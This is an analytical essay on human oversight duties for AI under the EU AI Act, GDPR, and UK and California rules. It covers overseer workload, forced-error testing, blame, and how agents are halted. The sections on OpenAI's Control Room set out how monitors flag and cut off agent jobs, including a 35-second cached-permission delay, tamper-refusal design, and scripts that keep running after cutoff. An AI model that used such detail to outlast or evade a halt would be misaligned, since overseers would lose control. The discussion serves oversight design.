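The Act's oversight duties cover systems it classifies as high-risk. They fall partly on the provider, which develops the system, and partly on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable an overseer to:

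- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

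The item on automation bias is the weakest, because, as Parasuraman and Manzey found, training does not prevent it.

The Act sets no exam for overseers, no renewal date, no supervision ratio and no minimum time per case. Suppose a recruiter oversees software that rejects job applicants and has 48 rejections to check in an eight-hour day. That leaves ten minutes for each. If the number rises to 480, the recruiter has one minute for each, with the same training and override button. A regulator could argue that oversight at that pace is not effective, or that the recruiter lacks the necessary support. But it would have to argue this case by case, and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

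Some flexibility is justified because a single supervision ratio would not suit both hiring software and power grids. Air traffic control is also flexible, but someone must work out a limit for each sector of airspace. Under the AI Act, the provider comes closest to having that job. It must describe the oversight measures in its instructions for use, which deployers must follow. It could therefore specify a maximum number of cases per hour, but a provider competing for customers has little reason to do so.

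### The two-person check

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose an arena is legally allowed to compare 100,000 visitors with a list of banned people, ten of whom are in the crowd. The system flags all ten, along with 100 visitors who only look similar. If a single reviewer wrongly confirms one in five of the lookalikes, the arena turns away 20 innocent people. Requiring a second, independent reviewer to confirm each match reduces that to four. But if each reviewer recognises 90% of the true matches, the second review also reduces the number of banned people caught from nine to about eight.

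Separate review matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it. Even reviewers who work separately see the same blurred image, so the real number of innocent people turned away would probably be between four and 20.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings can be especially harmful because it could lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim.

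### The 2026 postponement and the literacy duty

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

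Officially, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the final text sets fixed start dates instead of linking the start to readiness. The duties will therefore start on those dates even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers postpone the duties again.

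A provider that lawfully sells a type of hiring software before December 2027 can keep selling the same type afterwards without taking on the new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption may help few providers of AI agents because they update their products often, though this depends largely on which updates count as significant.

The amendment also weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which reaches the most people because it applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of it. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level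 of AI literacy of any individual".

A&O Shearman calls this an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary one. A company that does nothing still breaks the law, but one that runs a suitable course probably complies even if half the staff learn nothing from it. Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. That concern is fair for a shop that uses a chatbot to write adverts, but the same wording covers a bank whose developers supervise agents with access to its payment system.

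### Spanish guidance and a draft standard

A non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), gives the most practical advice so far on Article 14. It recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether overseers notice. In one example, a system that manages insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose. The doctor has to identify the error, mark it and enter the right dose.

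The guide limits forced errors to test environments, because a forced error in live use could cause a real one. This is clearly right for insulin. But people expect errors in a test, so testing during normal work would give a more realistic result where a company can block the forced error from taking effect.

AESIA also recommends that organisations evaluate what overseers have learned from training, especially when a new version of the system arrives. The system should record what it proposed and what the person finally did. Every system should also have a way to deactivate it immediately.

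The guide is less convincing on workload. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many, rather than review actions afterwards, because some harm is hard to reverse. That concern is sound, but when Anthropic's paid testers worked through dozens of permission prompts, they let most of the dangerous commands through. AESIA sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases, so an organisation could follow this recommendation and still exhaust its reviewers.

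A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, may eventually fill some of these gaps. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, described the standard in February as still under development. One planned topic is the competence requirements that providers must state in their instructions for use.

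This would tie the overseer's qualifications to a particular system, much as a unit endorsement ties an air traffic controller to particular airspace. However, the provider would write the requirements for its own customers' staff. Demanding requirements make a product more expensive to use, so a provider may prefer vague ones.

### Software agents outside the duties

Whether the oversight duties apply to a software agent depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends for it, and much less on how much damage it could do.

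| Agent's work | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the code of a payment system | Normally no | Software development is not on the high-risk list |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is listed |
| Scoring people's creditworthiness | Yes | Listed |
| Detecting financial fraud | Normally no | Excluded from the entry on credit scoring |
| Sending out ambulances | Yes | Listed |
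| Driving a robotaxi | Not directly | Vehicle law covers it |
| Organising someone's private email | No | Personal use is outside the deployer's duties |

A developer who supervises ten coding agents on a bank's live systems therefore usually falls under the literacy duty alone, while a recruiter who checks one ranking tool falls under the full set of duties from December 2027. They are treated differently because lawmakers wrote the list largely to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs, loans and public services. As a result, the Act's strongest rules on competence do not apply to most people who supervise fleets of software agents.

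An agent can become high-risk when someone puts it to a new use. A company that adapts a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties. A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

For vehicles and aircraft, the EU intends to write requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 into the laws for each sector. That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26. A robotaxi may therefore eventually need controls that permit effective oversight, while the rules on who can use those controls come from other laws, as they do for Germany's technical supervisor.

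### Laws that depend on human involvement

The AI Act attaches duties to a system whether or not a person makes the final decision, but Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on whether one does. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent.

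The word "solely" gives companies an incentive to add a person. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month. A clerk who spends 30 seconds confirming each result needs about 83 hours, roughly half of a full-time job. Reviewing each application for 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours, or nearly 16 full-time jobs. If the law treats both as human involvement, the lender can avoid the restriction by paying half a salary, and applicants lose protection without getting a real review.

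European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines are influential, but the article itself contains no such definition.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the applicant might have had nobody to challenge, because the bank could say that a person had decided and might not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

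Under the ruling, what determined the refusal matters more than who signed it. It remains unclear how much a bank must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases may be accepting it without review, or may have checked each case and found that the score was usually right. Records of decisions cannot show which happened, but planting some wrong scores among the applications could show whether reviewers catch them.

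Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also relaxed the rules so that companies can make most automated decisions without a person, as long as they tell the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. A British company therefore has less reason than a French one to use a token reviewer, because it can usually automate the decision openly.

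California's privacy regulator has the most detailed definition of human involvement of the three. Its rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 1, 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Without such a person, the company must notify people in advance, explain its use of the technology on request, and usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human.

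The lender's clerk, who spends 30 seconds on each loan application, would probably fail this test, because nobody can analyse an application in that time. The lender would then have to pay for real reviews or give applicants their rights. Either result is better for applicants than a token check. But the rule sets no minimum review time, so an investigator would need records of how long reviews took and what the reviewers could see.

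A narrow definition can also leave people unprotected, because the technology falls outside the rules if a reviewer meets all three conditions but still defers to the software. California's separate regulations on employment discrimination avoid this problem by also covering systems that assist a human decision, so an employer cannot avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

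Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even when lawmakers are sincere. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because promising that a person will check the output makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt.

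Suppose a council would tolerate wrongly refusing benefits to 2% of applicants, and is considering software that wrongly refuses 10%. The software is acceptable only if caseworkers catch four in five of its errors. The council assumes they will and buys it. If they catch only two in five, the council wrongly refuses 6% of applicants, three times what it was prepared to accept. It may then blame the caseworkers instead of questioning the purchase.

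A defender of oversight could reply that 6% is still better than 10%. This answers Green if the council would have bought the software anyway, because the caseworkers then help. But if the council bought it only because of the promised checks, and the old process wrongly refused 3%, the oversight policy made applicants worse off.

Human performance may also have more room to improve than Green's conclusion might imply. People in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment got much better at fixing hidden faults within a single session, which suggests that the failure rate depends partly on training and working conditions.

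Green's alternative to simply removing the human is to make an agency first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Forced errors like AESIA's could supply some of the evidence. If the caseworkers caught 90 of 100 planted errors, the council could be fairly confident that they would catch more than 80% of similar ones. It would need to run the test at the normal workload and count false alarms too.

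Public approval suits a benefits office better than a software company, which could not practically hold a consultation before each developer starts an agent. But the company could still gather evidence that people can catch errors before relying on them to do so.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when a complex automated system fails, moral and legal responsibility may fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

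The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, while the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she deserved some of the blame, because she could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. The description would better fit a reviewer who approves a harmful action as the four-hundredth request of the day, after a manager has doubled the workload.

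The AI Act gives the employee at the screen some protection by placing the duties on providers and deployers. Its record-keeping rules help less. For remote biometric identification, the system's logs must identify the people who verified each match, but they need not show how long those people had or how many other matches were waiting. An investigator can therefore easily identify the two people who verified a match, but will have difficulty tracing the staffing decision behind their workload. A deployer could correct this cheaply by recording the length of the queue and the time spent on each case.

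Overseers should sometimes be accountable, because someone who faces no consequences for approving requests unread has less reason to read them. It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they could see and change in the time they had, and to hold the organisation responsible for the rest. Participants in the *ParallelPilot* experiment noticed more with the new display but gained no measurable control, so the better display should not make them more blameworthy.

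### How quickly an agent stops

Article 14 requires a stop button "or a similar procedure" but sets no time limit for it to take effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, gives one of the few public estimates of stopping time. It says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the Control Room system tracks every research job that runs one of the company's models, and works with software that monitors for misbehaviour. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a job is stopped. The monitor identifies the job to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse. There is a delay of up to 35 seconds because the servers temporarily store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying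 to shorten it.

At the writing speeds *ParallelPilot* cites, an agent could produce roughly 900 to 1,200 words in 35 seconds, enough for many commands. Cutting off the model stops it from choosing further actions, but a script it has already started may keep running, and a database it was moving could be left half moved. The AI Act's phrase "in a safe state" is useful because a fast stop can leave software in a worse condition than a slightly slower one that completes or reverses the current step.

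The 35 seconds also start only after a person or the monitoring software decides to intervene. In August 2026, TechSpot reported that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff could not dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they had to pause the activity. At those limits, a job could run for just over an hour after detection, and the halt would take up about 1% of that time. The monitoring software can sometimes pause a job directly, which would be much quicker. When it doesn't, faster alerts and decisions would save far more time than eliminating the 35-second halt.

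Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. A smaller company might hesitate to devote that much to monitoring. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers research and that customer services have separate arrangements, but a smaller company might wrongly assume that buying access to OpenAI's models includes the 35-second stop.

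### The cost to the person who stops it

An overseer who can stop an agent instantly may still be afraid to do so. Suppose an alert means there is a 1% chance that an agent will do €1 million of damage, and stopping the agent costs €2,000 in lost work. The expected damage is €10,000, so the company should want its staff to stop the agent every time. But 99 out of 100 stops will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who sees only the lost work may decide that the overseer is too cautious, and the overseer may learn to delay stopping agents.

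Articles 14 and 26 do not explicitly protect an employee in this position. "Authority" could be read to include the freedom to stop a system without punishment, and "support" might include having a manager defend the decision. A deployer could make this clear by judging stops by what the overseer knew at the time rather than by what happened later.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule deals with the same problem by making a pause the default. Work continues only if someone dismisses the alert, so an employee who is unsure does not have to justify a pause. Toyota's factories have long used a similar arrangement. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they cannot fix it before the car reaches the end of that workstation. Tired staff could still defeat OpenAI's rule by dismissing alerts without investigating them.

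### Local and central stopping power

A developer who can halt one coding agent has local stopping power. So does a robotaxi assistant who can stop one car, an ability that California's testing rules require. Central stopping power lets a person or team halt many agents at once, including agents that other people supervise.

The local supervisor usually knows the task and can tell an odd but correct action from a harmful one, but may also want the work finished and see only their own agents. If a faulty update affects 1,000 agents under 200 developers, and each developer notices only after seeing a mistake, some agents could keep running for hours. A central team that recognises the pattern in the first three cases could stop all 1,000.

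Centralizing power also has weaknesses. The team may know little about any single job, so it will stop useful work along with the harmful. Centralization also creates a single point of failure. OpenAI designed Control Room to refuse all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, so nobody can escape a halt by disabling the controls. But this means a fault in Control Room could interrupt every research job it covers. That is tolerable for research, where the main loss is time, but much less so for a hospital that relies on agents to send out test results.

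A central order for vehicles to stop immediately could itself be dangerous. Thousands of robotaxis halting in their lanes would block far more streets than the San Francisco blackout did. A safer central order would tell cars to take no new passengers and pull over to the kerb in stages, while assistants would keep the power to stop an individual car at once.

The two powers can conflict when an agent is restarted. If a developer halts an agent because its changes look wrong, and a central team restarts all idle agents an hour later, the restart overrides the developer's decision. A company can prevent this by recording who ordered each stop and why, and by requiring someone to resolve the problem before the agent runs again. After a serious stop, that person should not be someone whose deadline depends on the restart.
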